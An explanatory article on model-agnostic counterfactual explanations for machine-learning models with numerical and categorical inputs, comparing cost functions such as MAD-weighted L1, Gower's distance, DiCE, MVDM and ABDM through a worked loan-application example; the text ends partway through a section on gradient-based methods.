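# Counterfactual explanations for models with numerical and categorical inputs: model-agnostic methods and their cost functions

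## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what must a method know about the model?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a model's input that would have led to a different prediction. In the standard example, a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the person would have received an offer with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a certain score because some variables had certain values, and that the score would have been different if those variables had taken other values "and all other variables had remained constant". Researchers call the original input the factual, the changed input the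 counterfactual, and the variables features.

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations so that people could understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change before applying again, without having to follow the internal workings of a model with perhaps millions of parameters. The underlying idea is older and comes from philosophy. David Lewis held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) notes that Lewis himself regarded this under-specified notion of closeness as the weak spot of his account. Machine learning has the same difficulty, because somebody has to choose a function that measures how far one input is from another.

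The difficulty is sharper when some features are numbers and others are categories, as in most records about people. Take an applicant with an income of 30,000 who asks for a loan over 48 months, lives in rented housing and has a temporary job. The bank's model refuses. Assume that any one of three changes, A, B or C, would win approval:

| | Income | Duration (months) | Housing | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
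| Factual | 30,000 | 48 | rented | temporary |
| A | 50,000 | 48 | rented | temporary |
| B | 30,000 | 48 | owned | temporary |
| C | 35,000 | 40 | rented | temporary |

All three are counterfactuals for the same refusal. The one the applicant receives depends on the method, especially its cost function. This function assigns a single number to each set of changes, and the method searches for changes that keep that number small.

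### The original objective

Wachter and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem. They look for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the factual, x′ the candidate counterfactual, f the trained model, f(x′) its output for the candidate, and y′ the output the person wants. The function d measures the distance between factual and candidate, and it is the cost function here. The positive number λ sets how much a miss of the target weighs against distance. Strictly, the formula also takes a maximum over λ, so that any miss becomes infinitely expensive. The problem then amounts to finding the smallest d(x, x′) for which f(x′) = y′, and Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers, give it in both forms.

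An invented example shows why λ has to grow. Suppose the model gives the applicant an approval score of 0.30, the bank approves scores of 0.50 or more, and the nearest input that scores 0.50 is at a distance of 0.5. The unchanged application has a distance of zero, so its objective is just the first term, λ × (0.30 − 0.50)², or 0.04λ. The approved input has a first term of zero, so its objective is its distance, 0.5. With λ = 1, the unchanged application has the lower objective, 0.04, so the minimum is still an input the bank would refuse. The approved input has a lower objective than the unchanged application only when λ exceeds 12.5. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly with a larger λ until the output is close enough to the target.

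The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the model's weights fixed. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard optimiser for neural networks, and reported that any optimiser able to train the model seemed to work equally well. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they started from several random inputs and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

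Later papers changed the loss term and the placement of λ. The squared term penalises a score of 0.70 as much as one of 0.30 when the target is 0.50, although the bank would approve the loan at 0.70. *FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) uses a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the score has passed the target by a set margin. In *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023), λ multiplies the cost term, so a larger λ pulls the counterfactual towards the factual instead of towards the target. Anyone comparing λ settings across papers has to check which term it multiplies.

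### What makes one counterfactual better than another

The objective contains two of the properties that researchers ask for. *Validity* means that the counterfactual receives the desired prediction, either the right class or a value in the right range. A, B and C are valid by assumption. *Proximity* means nearness to the factual under a stated distance. If the distance is the sum of the changes, C is nearer than A whenever taking eight months off the loan adds less distance than a 15,000 change in income. B involves no numerical change, so its rank depends entirely on the distance assigned to moving from renting to owning.

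*Sparsity* concerns how many features change. A and B each change one, and C changes two. Verma and colleagues favor few changes because people find short explanations easier to follow.

*Plausibility* is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real data. In *counterfactuals*, which describes an R package, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) measure it by the distance to the nearest training records. In *CEL*, a benchmark of counterfactual methods, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) use the probability density that a separate model assigns to the counterfactual. B may do badly on either measure. If hardly anyone in the bank's records owns a home on an income of 30,000 and a temporary contract, the model was trained on very few cases like B, and the data give little support for its decision to approve B.

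*Actionability* means that a counterfactual changes only features the person can change, and only in possible directions. It cannot, for example, change someone's country of birth or lower their age. Some features can change only indirectly. Verma and colleagues mention the credit score, which changes only as a result of changes in other things, such as income. In the running example, the applicant can shorten the loan on the application form, but a pay rise depends on an employer, and buying a house depends on much more.

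*Feasibility* is best taken as plausibility and actionability together, but the word has no settled meaning. Verma and colleagues use it for a measure of whether the changes respect known causal relations between features. A counterfactual that adds a new degree but leaves age unchanged is impossible, for example, because earning a degree takes years. Dandl and colleagues observe that most methods disregard causality because the causal graph is rarely known.

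These properties conflict with one another, as changes A, B and C show. A is sparser than C, but C may well be nearer because it requires only a quarter of the extra income. B is as sparse as A and, under a distance that gives little weight to categorical changes, nearer than both A and C. But making B plausible might mean adding a higher income and a permanent job, which would turn one change into three and increase the distance. If the applicant cannot raise their income, only B remains, which means buying a house on 30,000 a year. Validity also conflicts with proximity. Dandl and colleagues point out that an input very close to the factual tends to get a similar prediction, while the applicant needs a different one.

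These conflicts also appeared when Furman and colleagues ran 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none led on every property. Some of the methods that returned the closest counterfactuals could place them in regions with little data, while a case-based method that stayed nearest to the data changed the inputs more. This is a good reason to offer more than one counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues had already recommended a varied set, and Dandl and colleagues argue that a set is more likely to contain an option that suits the person's unstated preferences.

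A counterfactual that is close to the original input is not necessarily a useful explanation. Freiesleben notes that the same objective also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool a model. He gives the example of an applicant who obtains a loan by declaring two more pets than she has. The change is tiny, but it would be poor advice. Even a sensible counterfactual describes the model rather than what will happen in the world. If an applicant spends five years working towards the required salary, she will also be five years older, and the bank may have replaced the model.

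### Predictions and categories as numbers

The loan model is a classifier, which assigns each input to a class, here "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers first compute a score for each class and then apply a threshold. A regressor predicts a number, such as the interest rate the bank would charge, and the person asking for an explanation has to name a target value or an acceptable range. Research has concentrated on classifiers. The definition used by Dandl and colleagues covers both kinds of model because it requires only that the prediction fall within a desired interval, which for a classifier can be a range of scores.

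Most models also need categories in numerical form. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. If housing can be rented, owned or free of charge, the three categories become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Coding them as 1, 2 and 3 would impose an order that the categories do not have.

One-hot encoding creates a problem for any search that changes the input in small steps. The point halfway between renting and owning is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which a neural network will score even though it doesn't correspond to any type of housing. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a single 0-or-1 variable for race in data on law students, where their search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. A method for mixed inputs therefore has to handle both numerical features, which can change by small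 amounts, and categorical features, which can only switch from one category to another.

### Levels of access to the model

Methods differ in what they require from the model, and Verma and colleagues distinguish three levels: complete internals, gradients, and the prediction function alone.

A gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. For the loan applicant, one calculation gives both how fast the score would rise with a little more income and how fast it would fall with a slightly longer loan. Gradient-based methods, including Wachter and colleagues' method, follow this slope, so they need a differentiable model, such as a neural network or a logistic regression. They don't work on a random forest, which combines many decision trees, because its output changes in jumps and is flat in between. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't indicate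 which way to change the inputs.

With access to the prediction function alone, a method can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and scores are more informative than labels. Suppose the method raises income to 32,000. If the model returns scores, a rise from 0.30 to 0.34 is evidence that more income helps. If it returns only labels, the output is "refuse" both times, which doesn't show whether the input is any closer to a different label. NICE, one of the methods in the package of Dandl and colleagues, uses scores. It takes a similar record from the training data and copies its values, one at a time, into the factual until the prediction changes.

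Some methods need data as well as access to the model. WhatIf, another method in the same package, needs only labels from the model in its original form, but it also needs past records, because it returns the nearest existing record with a different prediction. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduces Growing Spheres, an algorithm for users who know neither how the model works nor what data it was trained on, such as a physician using a diagnostic tool. The algorithm generates artificial inputs in widening layers around the factual until one of them gets a different label.

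Without data, a method cannot check whether a counterfactual resembles any real case. Laugel and colleagues accept that some results may be absurd, because they aim to learn about the classifier rather than the world. According to Verma and colleagues, Growing Spheres leaves out categorical features. On the loan application, it could therefore find A or C but never B.

A method that lacks access to a model's gradients can also take them from a copy. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi assume that they see only the labels the model outputs, so they train a second, differentiable model to reproduce those labels and use its gradients. Freiesleben had earlier called such copies controversial for explanations, because a counterfactual that works on the copy may fail on the original. This concern is valid, but each counterfactual is easy to check by submitting it to the original model.

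### What "model-agnostic" means

"Model-agnostic" usually describes methods that work for any kind of model because they use only its outputs. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) describes this as treating the model as a black box. Verma and colleagues likewise class black-box methods as model-agnostic and gradient-based ones as limited to differentiable models.

Not everyone uses "model-agnostic" this way. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) presents MACE, a method that handles logistic regression and neural networks as well as models without useful gradients, such as decision trees and random forests. MACE requires the model written out as a program, which it translates into logical formulas instead of querying the model. For a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf becomes a formula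 that lists the conditions along the way and the resulting decision. MACE is therefore agnostic about the type of model but requires complete access to its internals.

Sources can also disagree about whether a single piece of software is model-agnostic. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) lists DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) as agnostic, whereas Panagiotou and Ntoutsi mark it as not model-agnostic. Both descriptions can arise because, according to its documentation, the library now contains gradient-based methods for differentiable models as well as sampling methods that work with any classifier or regressor. The term "black box" is no more reliable as a guide to what a method must know about the model. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* applies it to a model whose gradients the method can use. Wachter and colleagues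 also compute gradients through the model, although they promise in their title not to open the black box. In their case, the person who receives the explanation does not see inside the model, but the party that computes it needs access to the gradients.

Freiesleben remarks that full access is the more realistic assumption for people who explain a model, since they commonly work for its owner. A bank with its own random forest could use MACE or a method that only sends queries. An outside auditor who can only submit applications and read the replies needs a query-only method.

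## How can a change in a number be weighed against a change of category?

A rise in an applicant's income from 30,000 to 50,000 can be measured, but no unit measures the gap between renting and owning a home. Any cost function for mixed features therefore contains an exchange rate, meaning the change in income or loan length that counts as much as one change of category. In some cost functions this rate is a parameter that someone sets, but in most it results from how the numbers are scaled, and readers have to work it out.

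Most cost functions measure the difference in each feature, put these differences on a common scale, and combine them into one number.

### Scaling numbers and counting mismatches

Scaling is necessary because raw differences depend on units. *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions* (Wilson and Martinez, 1997), a study of distances for classifiers that work by finding similar past cases, gives the example of one feature that runs from 1 to 1,000 and another that runs from 1 to 10. The feature with the wider range usually dominates the distance. In the loan example, an unscaled income rise of 5,000 would count 625 times as much as shortening the loan by eight months.

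Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). To find the MAD of income, take the median income, then the absolute difference between each person's income and that median, and then the median of those differences. For incomes of 20,000, 25,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 200,000, the median is 30,000, the differences are 10,000, 5,000, 0, 10,000 and 170,000, and the MAD is 10,000. It would still be 10,000 if the highest earner made two million. The distance is then

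d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where the sum runs over all features k. A sum of absolute differences has the name L1, or Manhattan, distance. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD so that a feature that varies widely in the data can also vary widely in a counterfactual, and because outliers affect it less than they affect the standard deviation. They present it as a sensible first choice that users should refine for each task.

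This formula has no separate rule for categories. Gower's distance, from 1971, does, and *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) describes variants of it as the common choice for mixed features. Dandl and colleagues write it as

d_G(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ δ_j

where p is the number of features. For a numerical feature, δ_j is the absolute difference divided by the feature's range, which is the largest value in the data minus the smallest. For a categorical feature, δ_j is 0 if the categories match and 1 if they differ. As long as the values stay within the range of the data, the result lies between 0 and 1.

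Several other distances use the same δ_j and combine them differently. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, add them up without dividing by p, which leaves the ranking of counterfactuals unchanged because p is the same for all of them. The heterogeneous Euclidean-overlap metric (HEOM), which Wilson and Martinez define, squares them before adding and then takes the square root:

HEOM(x, x′) = √(Σ δ_j²)

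It also sets δ_j to 1 when a value is missing, so an unknown income counts as much as a difference across the whole income range.

### Three cost functions, three different answers

Suppose that incomes in the bank's data have a range of 100,000 and a MAD of 10,000, and that loan durations have a range of 50 months and a MAD of 5. A raises income by 20,000. B changes housing from rented to owned. C raises income by 5,000 and shortens the loan by 8 months. Three common cost functions give these results:

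| Cost function | A | B | C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range-scaled L1, mismatch costs 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21 | A |
| MAD-weighted L1, mismatch costs 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 | B |
| Squared Euclidean, range-scaled and one-hot | 0.04 | 2 | 0.0025 + 0.0256 = 0.0281 | C |

The applicant, the model and the three options are the same in every row, but each row would produce a different explanation.

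B moves from last place to first between the top two rows because the scaling changes the cost of a change in income relative to a change of category. With range scaling, one change of category costs as much as crossing the entire range of a number, which for income is 100,000. With MAD scaling, it costs as much as a change of one MAD, which for income is 10,000. The rise of 20,000 in A lies between these two amounts, so A costs less than B with range scaling and more with MAD scaling. Replacing the range with the MAD always at least doubles the cost of numerical changes relative to a change of category, because a feature's MAD can never exceed half its range.

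C has the lowest value in the bottom row because squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones. A and C are almost equal under L1, at 0.20 and 0.21, but C spreads its change over two features, and the squares of 0.05 and 0.16 add up to less than the square of 0.20.

A linear model shows why this happens. Suppose one scaled unit of extra income raises the approval score by 0.2, one scaled unit of shorter duration raises it by 0.1, and the applicant needs another 0.2. Under L1, the lowest-cost solution is one unit of income alone, at a cost of 1, because a unit of duration has the same cost but raises the score half as much. Under the squared distance, 0.8 units of income and 0.4 units of duration reach the same score at a cost of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, so both features change. Wachter and colleagues prefer L1 because it favours sparse counterfactuals.

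Squaring also raises the cost of a category change relative to small numerical changes. The square of a fraction is smaller than the fraction, so A's cost falls from 0.20 to 0.04. A category change cannot be fractional, and in one-hot encoding it changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so B's cost is 1² + 1² = 2. B's cost is 5 times A's in the top row and 50 times A's in the bottom row. HEOM counts a mismatch once instead of twice, but it also gives C the lowest cost, at about 0.17, compared with 0.20 for A and 1 for B. NICE and HEOM therefore rank A and C differently even though they start from the same differences in each feature.

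Using sparsity alone as the cost avoids the exchange rate. But the count of changed features, or L0 distance, treats an income rise of 1 the same as a rise of a million, so researchers usually combine it with something else. Schleich, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *GeCo*, use a weighted mix of the L0 count, the range-scaled L1 sum and the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any one feature. They intend the count to limit how many features change, the sum to account for the average change, and the maximum to prevent an extreme change in one feature. A ties with B on the count and has the lowest sum, while C has the smallest maximum (0.16, against 0.20 for A), so the choice between A and C depends on the weights. B cannot have the lowest cost if all the weights are positive, because it is no better than A on any of the three measures.

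MOC, the multi-objective method in Dandl and colleagues' package, returns a set of counterfactuals with different trade-offs between proximity, sparsity and other goals, so users don't have to weight these goals in advance. But MOC measures proximity with Gower's distance, which still sets how much a change in a number counts relative to a change of category.

### The law-school data

Wachter and colleagues showed the effect of scaling on real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam (LSAT) score. For five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. To rule out impossible values for race, they fixed it at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, and kept the closer result. The table shows the results for three of the students.

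| Student | Original | Squared Euclidean, unscaled | Squared Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | L1, scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPA 3.7, LSAT 48.0, white | −1.6, 45.9, white | 3.5, 33.1, white | 3.7, 32.4, white |
| 3 | GPA 3.3, LSAT 28.0, Black | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| 5 | GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3, white | 8.4, 20.6, white | 2.9, 34.1, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

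The network predicted an above-average grade for student 2, so that student's counterfactuals are lower. The unscaled distance produced a GPA of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another because it counts one GPA point the same as one LSAT point, although GPAs cover a much narrower range. For student 5, the change to a GPA of 8.4 and an LSAT score of 20.6 has a squared distance of about 38. Raising the LSAT score to 34.9 and leaving the GPA alone would give a squared distance of about 276, so the search returned the impossible GPA.

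Scaling by the standard deviation brought the GPAs back to ordinary values, though most still changed slightly. The MAD-weighted L1 distance, which tends to produce sparse changes, left the GPA unchanged for all five students, so the explanation for student 5 needs only one sentence about the exam score. Because the two distances differ in both scale and squaring, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the MAD. The printed formula for the scaled version also divides the squared difference by the standard deviation instead of its square, so the result still depends on the units. The example covers only five students and one network, but it clearly shows that the unscaled distance fails.

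Under every distance, the counterfactuals for both Black students in the sample changed race to white. Wachter and colleagues point out that such a counterfactual is evidence that the prediction depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race is irrelevant. If the cost function penalized a change of race heavily enough, the search would look for another way to reach the target, and the counterfactuals would no longer reveal the dependence.

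### Outliers and features that hardly vary

The range depends only on the largest and smallest values, so a single outlier can change every cost. Wilson and Martinez describe a feature whose values lie between 0 and 10 except for one value of 50, possibly an error. Dividing by the range then makes almost every difference less than 0.2. In the loan data, one mistyped duration could increase the range from 50 to 500 months. The cost of the eight months in C would then fall from 0.16 to 0.016, C's total would fall to 0.066, and C would replace A as the lowest-cost change. As remedies, Wilson and Martinez mention dividing by the standard deviation instead, or discarding the highest and lowest few percent of values before computing the range.

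The MAD resists outliers but fails when more than half of the values are equal. The median is then that common value, and most deviations from it are zero, so the MAD is zero too. Dividing by it leaves the cost undefined, or infinite if the software allows division by zero.

Both scales fail on the capital gain feature in the census data used in *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), which presents an interactive program for probing models. In these data, 90% of people have a capital gain of zero, while a few have gains of up to 100,000, so the MAD is zero and the range is about 100,000. In one example from the paper, raising a person's capital gain from 3,411 to 20,000 increased a neural network's score for a high income from 0.336 to 0.991. With range scaling, this change adds only about 0.17 to the distance, a sixth of one category mismatch, although most people have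 no capital gains. With MAD scaling, the distance is not finite, because the change is divided by zero. Anyone implementing a MAD-based distance must choose a substitute for the MAD in such columns, and that choice becomes part of the cost function.

Columns of zeros and ones have the same problem. If 60% of applicants rent, the column for renting has a median of 1 and a MAD of 0. The MAD is 0 in any 0-or-1 column where one value is more common than the other, so the MAD formula doesn't work directly on one-hot categories. This is a practical reason to give categories their own rule.

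### What one change of category costs

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, the paper that introduced DiCE, use separate averages for the two types of feature:

dist_cont = (1/d_cont) Σ |x_p − x′_p| / MAD_p

dist_cat = (1/d_cat) Σ [1 if the categories differ, otherwise 0]

The paper's evaluation of counterfactuals reports proximity separately for continuous and categorical features, which avoids setting an exchange rate between them. Adding the two averages sets a rate that depends on how many features of each type the data contain. One categorical mismatch then counts as much as a change of d_cont/d_cat MADs in a continuous feature, where d_cont and d_cat are the numbers of continuous and categorical features. The LendingClub loan data have four features of each type, so the rate is one MAD. In the German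 credit data, with 5 continuous and 15 categorical features, it is a third of a MAD. In COMPAS, a dataset on bail decisions with one continuous and four categorical features, it is a quarter of a MAD.

In the running example, which has two features of each type, the sum of the averages is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.05 for C. If the bank records three more numerical features and none of the options changes them, A falls to 0.4 and C to 0.42, while B stays at 0.5. A now has the lowest sum, although the options are the same as before. Gower's distance doesn't have this problem, because it divides every feature's contribution by the same p.

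Encoding can affect the cost in similar ways. Type of job, which is either temporary or permanent, can be encoded in one 0-or-1 column or in two one-hot columns. Under L1, a switch from temporary to permanent costs 1 with one column and 2 with two. Analysts sometimes drop one column of a longer one-hot code because the others determine it. If they drop the column for renting from the housing code, the codes become (0, 0) for rented, (1, 0) for owned and (0, 1) for free housing. Moving from rented to owned then costs 1, while moving from owned to free costs 2. A rule that compares the categories directly gives the same cost under any encoding.

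The encoding can also differ between search and evaluation. During the search, Mothilal and colleagues scale continuous features to between 0 and 1 and treat each one-hot column as a continuous variable in the same range. For the evaluation, they return the continuous features to their original scale, and they note that the two measures of continuous proximity differ slightly. A proximity score may therefore not measure exactly what the search minimised.

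Wexler and colleagues divide numerical differences by the standard deviation and set the cost of a category mismatch to the probability that any two records share the same value of that feature. If 50% of applicants rent, 40% own and 10% live free of charge, the cost is 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42. The cost is low for features whose values vary a lot and close to 1 for features where almost everyone has the same value, much as dividing a number by its spread gives less weight to differences in widely varying features. By default, their tool adds the results as an L1 sum, with L2 as an option.

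However, variety in the data is a poor guide to how hard a change is. The LendingClub data include the applicant's state of residence. If 50 states were equally common, moving to another state would cost 0.02, about a twentieth of the cost of moving from a rented to an owned home. Mothilal and colleagues make the same objection to frequency-based distances in general, because a new educational degree is hard to obtain however common each level is in the data. They therefore use a 0-or-1 mismatch, but this gives a new degree the same cost as any other change of category.

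Brughmans and colleagues call the What-If Tool's metric only slightly different from their own, because it divides by the standard deviation where theirs divides by the range. The loan example shows that this difference can change which counterfactual is closest. If the standard deviations are 15,000 for income and 7.5 months for duration, the What-If Tool's distance is 1.33 for A, 0.42 for B and 1.40 for C. B is therefore the closest, whereas A is the closest under NICE's distance.

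Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo (2024), in *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, set the exchange rate with an explicit parameter, λ. They minimise a categorical distance plus λ times the Euclidean distance between the numerical features, which they first normalise to lie between 0 and 1. A larger λ gives numerical changes more weight relative to categorical ones. The categorical distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If the sets contain the categories of each record, the factual {rented, temporary} and B {owned, temporary} share one of three distinct items, so the distance is 2/3. With ten categorical features, one change would leave nine shared items out of eleven, and the distance would be 2/11. The same λ therefore gives different exchange rates in datasets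 with different numbers of categorical features.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, a method for finding counterfactuals that stay valid across many similarly accurate models, allow a separate weight for each categorical feature. For standardised data, in which one unit is one standard deviation, they define the mixed distance

√( Σ_cont (x_j − x′_j)² + Σ_cat u_j · [1 if the categories differ, otherwise 0] )

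where u_j is the weight on categorical feature j. With the standard deviations assumed above, A has a distance of 1.33 and C of 1.12. B's distance is the square root of the housing weight, so B is the cheapest if the weight is below about 1.25, and C is the cheapest if it is higher. A very large weight would in effect freeze housing at its present value. The formula leaves open where the weights should come from, and Turbal and colleagues use plain Euclidean distance in their own analysis and experiments. Mothilal and colleagues regard an interactive interface, through which users enter their own preferences, as the ideal solution.

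The table shows how much the exchange rates differ for the same loan data. Each row gives the income change that has the same cost as moving from rented to owned housing.

| Cost function | Equivalent change in income |
|---|---|
| What-If Tool, L1 | 6,300 |
| MAD-weighted L1, mismatch costs 1 | 10,000 |
| Sum of DiCE's two averages, two features of each type | 10,000 |
| ElliCE's mixed distance, housing weight 1 | 15,000 |
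| Gower's distance, NICE's distance or HEOM | 100,000 |
| Squared Euclidean, range-scaled and one-hot | about 141,000 |

The largest rate is about 22 times the smallest. These rates reflect no information about housing or wages beyond the spread of values in the bank's records.

### Treating some categories as closer than others

A 0-or-1 mismatch also makes all categories of a feature equally far apart, so going from a bachelor's degree to a master's counts as much as going from leaving school early to a doctorate. Duong, Li and Xu (2021) criticise it in *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* because it cannot express how similar two categories are.

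The simplest way to handle categories with a natural order is to number them. Schleich and colleagues do this and divide differences by the range. With six levels of education from dropout to doctorate, each step adds 0.2 to the cost. This preserves the order but assumes that all steps are equal, so finishing school adds as much as completing a doctorate after a master's. Numbering does not work for housing, which has no natural order.

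*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) infers the distances between categories from data instead. Its search moves an input in small steps towards typical members of the target class, which requires putting the categories on a numerical scale. The paper uses two existing measures to find the distance between each pair.

The Modified Value Distance Metric (MVDM) compares how the model classifies records in each category:

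d(v₁, v₂) = Σ_i | c₁ⁱ/c₁ − c₂ⁱ/c₂ |^α

Here c₁ is the number of records with category v₁, c₁ⁱ is the number of those that the model puts in class i, and c₂ and c₂ⁱ are the same counts for v₂. Van Looveren and Klaise set α to 1. Suppose the bank's model approves 40 of 100 renters, 35 of 50 owners and 9 of 20 people with free housing. The approval rates are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.45, and the refusal rates are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.55. The distance between renting and owning is

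|0.40 − 0.70| + |0.60 − 0.30| = 0.60

By the same calculation, free housing is at a distance of 0.10 from renting and 0.50 from owning.

MVDM thus measures how similar the outcomes are. Wilson and Martinez illustrate the older metric it derives from with a classifier that recognises apples. Red and green count as close because red and green objects are about equally likely to be apples, while red and blue count as far apart. They extend the idea to numbers with the example of fighter pilots. People who are far too short or far too tall are all poor candidates, so a distance based on outcomes can place the two groups near each other. This is useful for predicting a class but odd as a cost for counterfactuals, because a person cannot easily move from one extreme to the other.

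MVDM also assigns the largest distances, on average, to the category changes most likely to help the applicant, however easy they would be in practice. With two classes, the distance is exactly twice the difference in approval rates. A switch between categories with equal approval rates therefore has a distance of zero, while a switch to a category with a much higher approval rate has a large distance.

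The Association-Based Distance Metric (ABDM) doesn't use the model's predictions. It compares what the other features look like in each category:

d(v₁, v₂) = Σ_{j≠i} Ψ( p(x_j | x_i = v₁), p(x_j | x_i = v₂) )

The feature in question is x_i, the sum runs over the other features x_j, and Ψ measures the difference between two probability distributions. Van Looveren and Klaise use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for Ψ and first sort numerical features into bins. For housing, the metric would compare the incomes, loan durations and jobs of renters with those of owners. If half of renters but 80% of owners have permanent jobs, the job feature contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22, to the distance from renting to owning. It contributes about 0.19 to the distance from owning to renting, because the divergence is not symmetric.

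When a feature is independent of all the others, ABDM sets every distance between its categories to zero, because the distributions are the same for every category. Van Looveren and Klaise recommend MVDM in such cases. Their software library, Alibi, also has an option that combines ABDM and MVDM, according to *Counterfactual explanations with one-hot encoded categorical variables*, a worked example by Seldon, the company behind the library.

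Once all pairwise distances between categories are known, Van Looveren and Klaise use multidimensional scaling to place the categories in a plane so that the distances between points match the known distances as closely as possible. They take the point farthest from the centre as the origin and represent each category by its distance from that origin. They then rescale these numbers to match the numerical features. After each step of the search, the method converts the current number back to the nearest category.

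In the MVDM example, the distances of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10 fit exactly on a line, with owning at 0, free housing at 0.50 and renting at 0.60. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, these positions become 0, 0.83 and 1. A move from renting to free housing then has an L1 distance of 0.17, and a move from renting to owning has a distance of 1, as it does under Gower's. The data determine the relative distances between the categories, but the rescaling determines how much a change of category counts against a change in income. A feature with only two categories gets the values 0 and 1 whatever its MVDM distance, so the result is the same as under the mismatch rule.

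Representing each category by a single number can also lose information. Suppose three categories are equally far apart in the original table of distances. If one becomes the origin, the other two receive the same number because they are equally far from it. The cost of switching between those two is then zero, despite the distance between them in the table.

Van Looveren and Klaise illustrate ABDM with education levels in census data. ABDM places the levels in an order that agrees with common sense, whereas an embedding based on how often each level occurs does not. Seldon describes the order as running from high-school dropout to doctorate, so the nearest changes from a bachelor's degree are a master's and an associate's degree. The distance does not distinguish moving up from moving down. It may reflect years of study only to the extent that people with similar education also have similar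 jobs, working hours and other characteristics. A single feature with a well-known order is an easy test, and it does not show how ABDM performs on features such as housing or occupation, which have no agreed order to check against.

Duong and colleagues replace explicit formulas with an encoder, a trained model that turns an input into a list of numbers. They use squared distances between these lists for categorical features and ordinary squared differences for continuous ones. In their view, the encoder captures the relationships between categories and saves people from assigning weights by hand. The exchange rate between the two kinds of change now depends on the scale of the encoder's output. If that output were twice as large, the squared distance for every change of category would be four times as large, while the squared difference for an income change would stay the same. An encoder's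 distance is also harder to trace to the data than an MVDM distance, which can be checked by counting records.

Wilson and Martinez propose setting the rate so that numerical and categorical features contribute about equally to the total on average. In their tests on 15 datasets with both types of feature, the average distance for a numerical feature was 0.299 after division by four standard deviations. Three versions of the outcome-based distance for categories averaged 0.422, 0.313 and 0.492. The version that averaged 0.313, the closest to the numerical average, also gave a nearest-neighbour classifier the highest average accuracy, 76.95%, against 66.09% and 76.25% for the other two.

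On 35 datasets with categorical features, the resulting mixed distance reached an average accuracy of 83.38%, compared with 80.11% for HEOM, which treats all categories as equally different. Distances between categories therefore contain information that helps predict a class. These experiments measured classification accuracy, not how to weigh changes a person might make. They support equal average contributions as a reasonable default for judging similarity, but leave open whether a move from renting to owning should count as much as 10,000 of extra income or 100,000.

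## How do gradient-based methods handle categories?

A gradient-based search changes the input in small steps, which works for numerical inputs such as income but not for categorical inputs such as housing. The problem arises at the first step.

### One step on the loan application

For each input column k, a gradient step on Wachter and colleagues' objective makes the update

x′_k ← x′_k − η [ 2λ(f(x′) − y′) · ∂f/∂x′_k + ∂d/∂x′_k ]

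where η, the step size, is a small positive number. The first term in the brackets moves the column in the direction that brings the score closer to the target. The second moves it back towards the factual.

In this example, the applicant's score is 0.30, the target is 0.50, λ is 10 and η is 0.01. The distance is the squared distance with range-scaled numbers and one-hot categories, and we assume that the score is linear near this application, with the slopes in the table. For income and duration, the slope is the change in the score across the feature's whole range, which is 100,000 for income and 50 months for duration. With these slopes, A, B and C score 0.50, 0.80 and 0.51, so all three are still valid. The distance has a slope of zero at the factual, so the first step changes each column by 0.04 times the slope of the score.

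| Column | Factual | Slope of the score | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 | 1.0 | 34,000 |
| Duration (months) | 48 | −1.0 | 46 |
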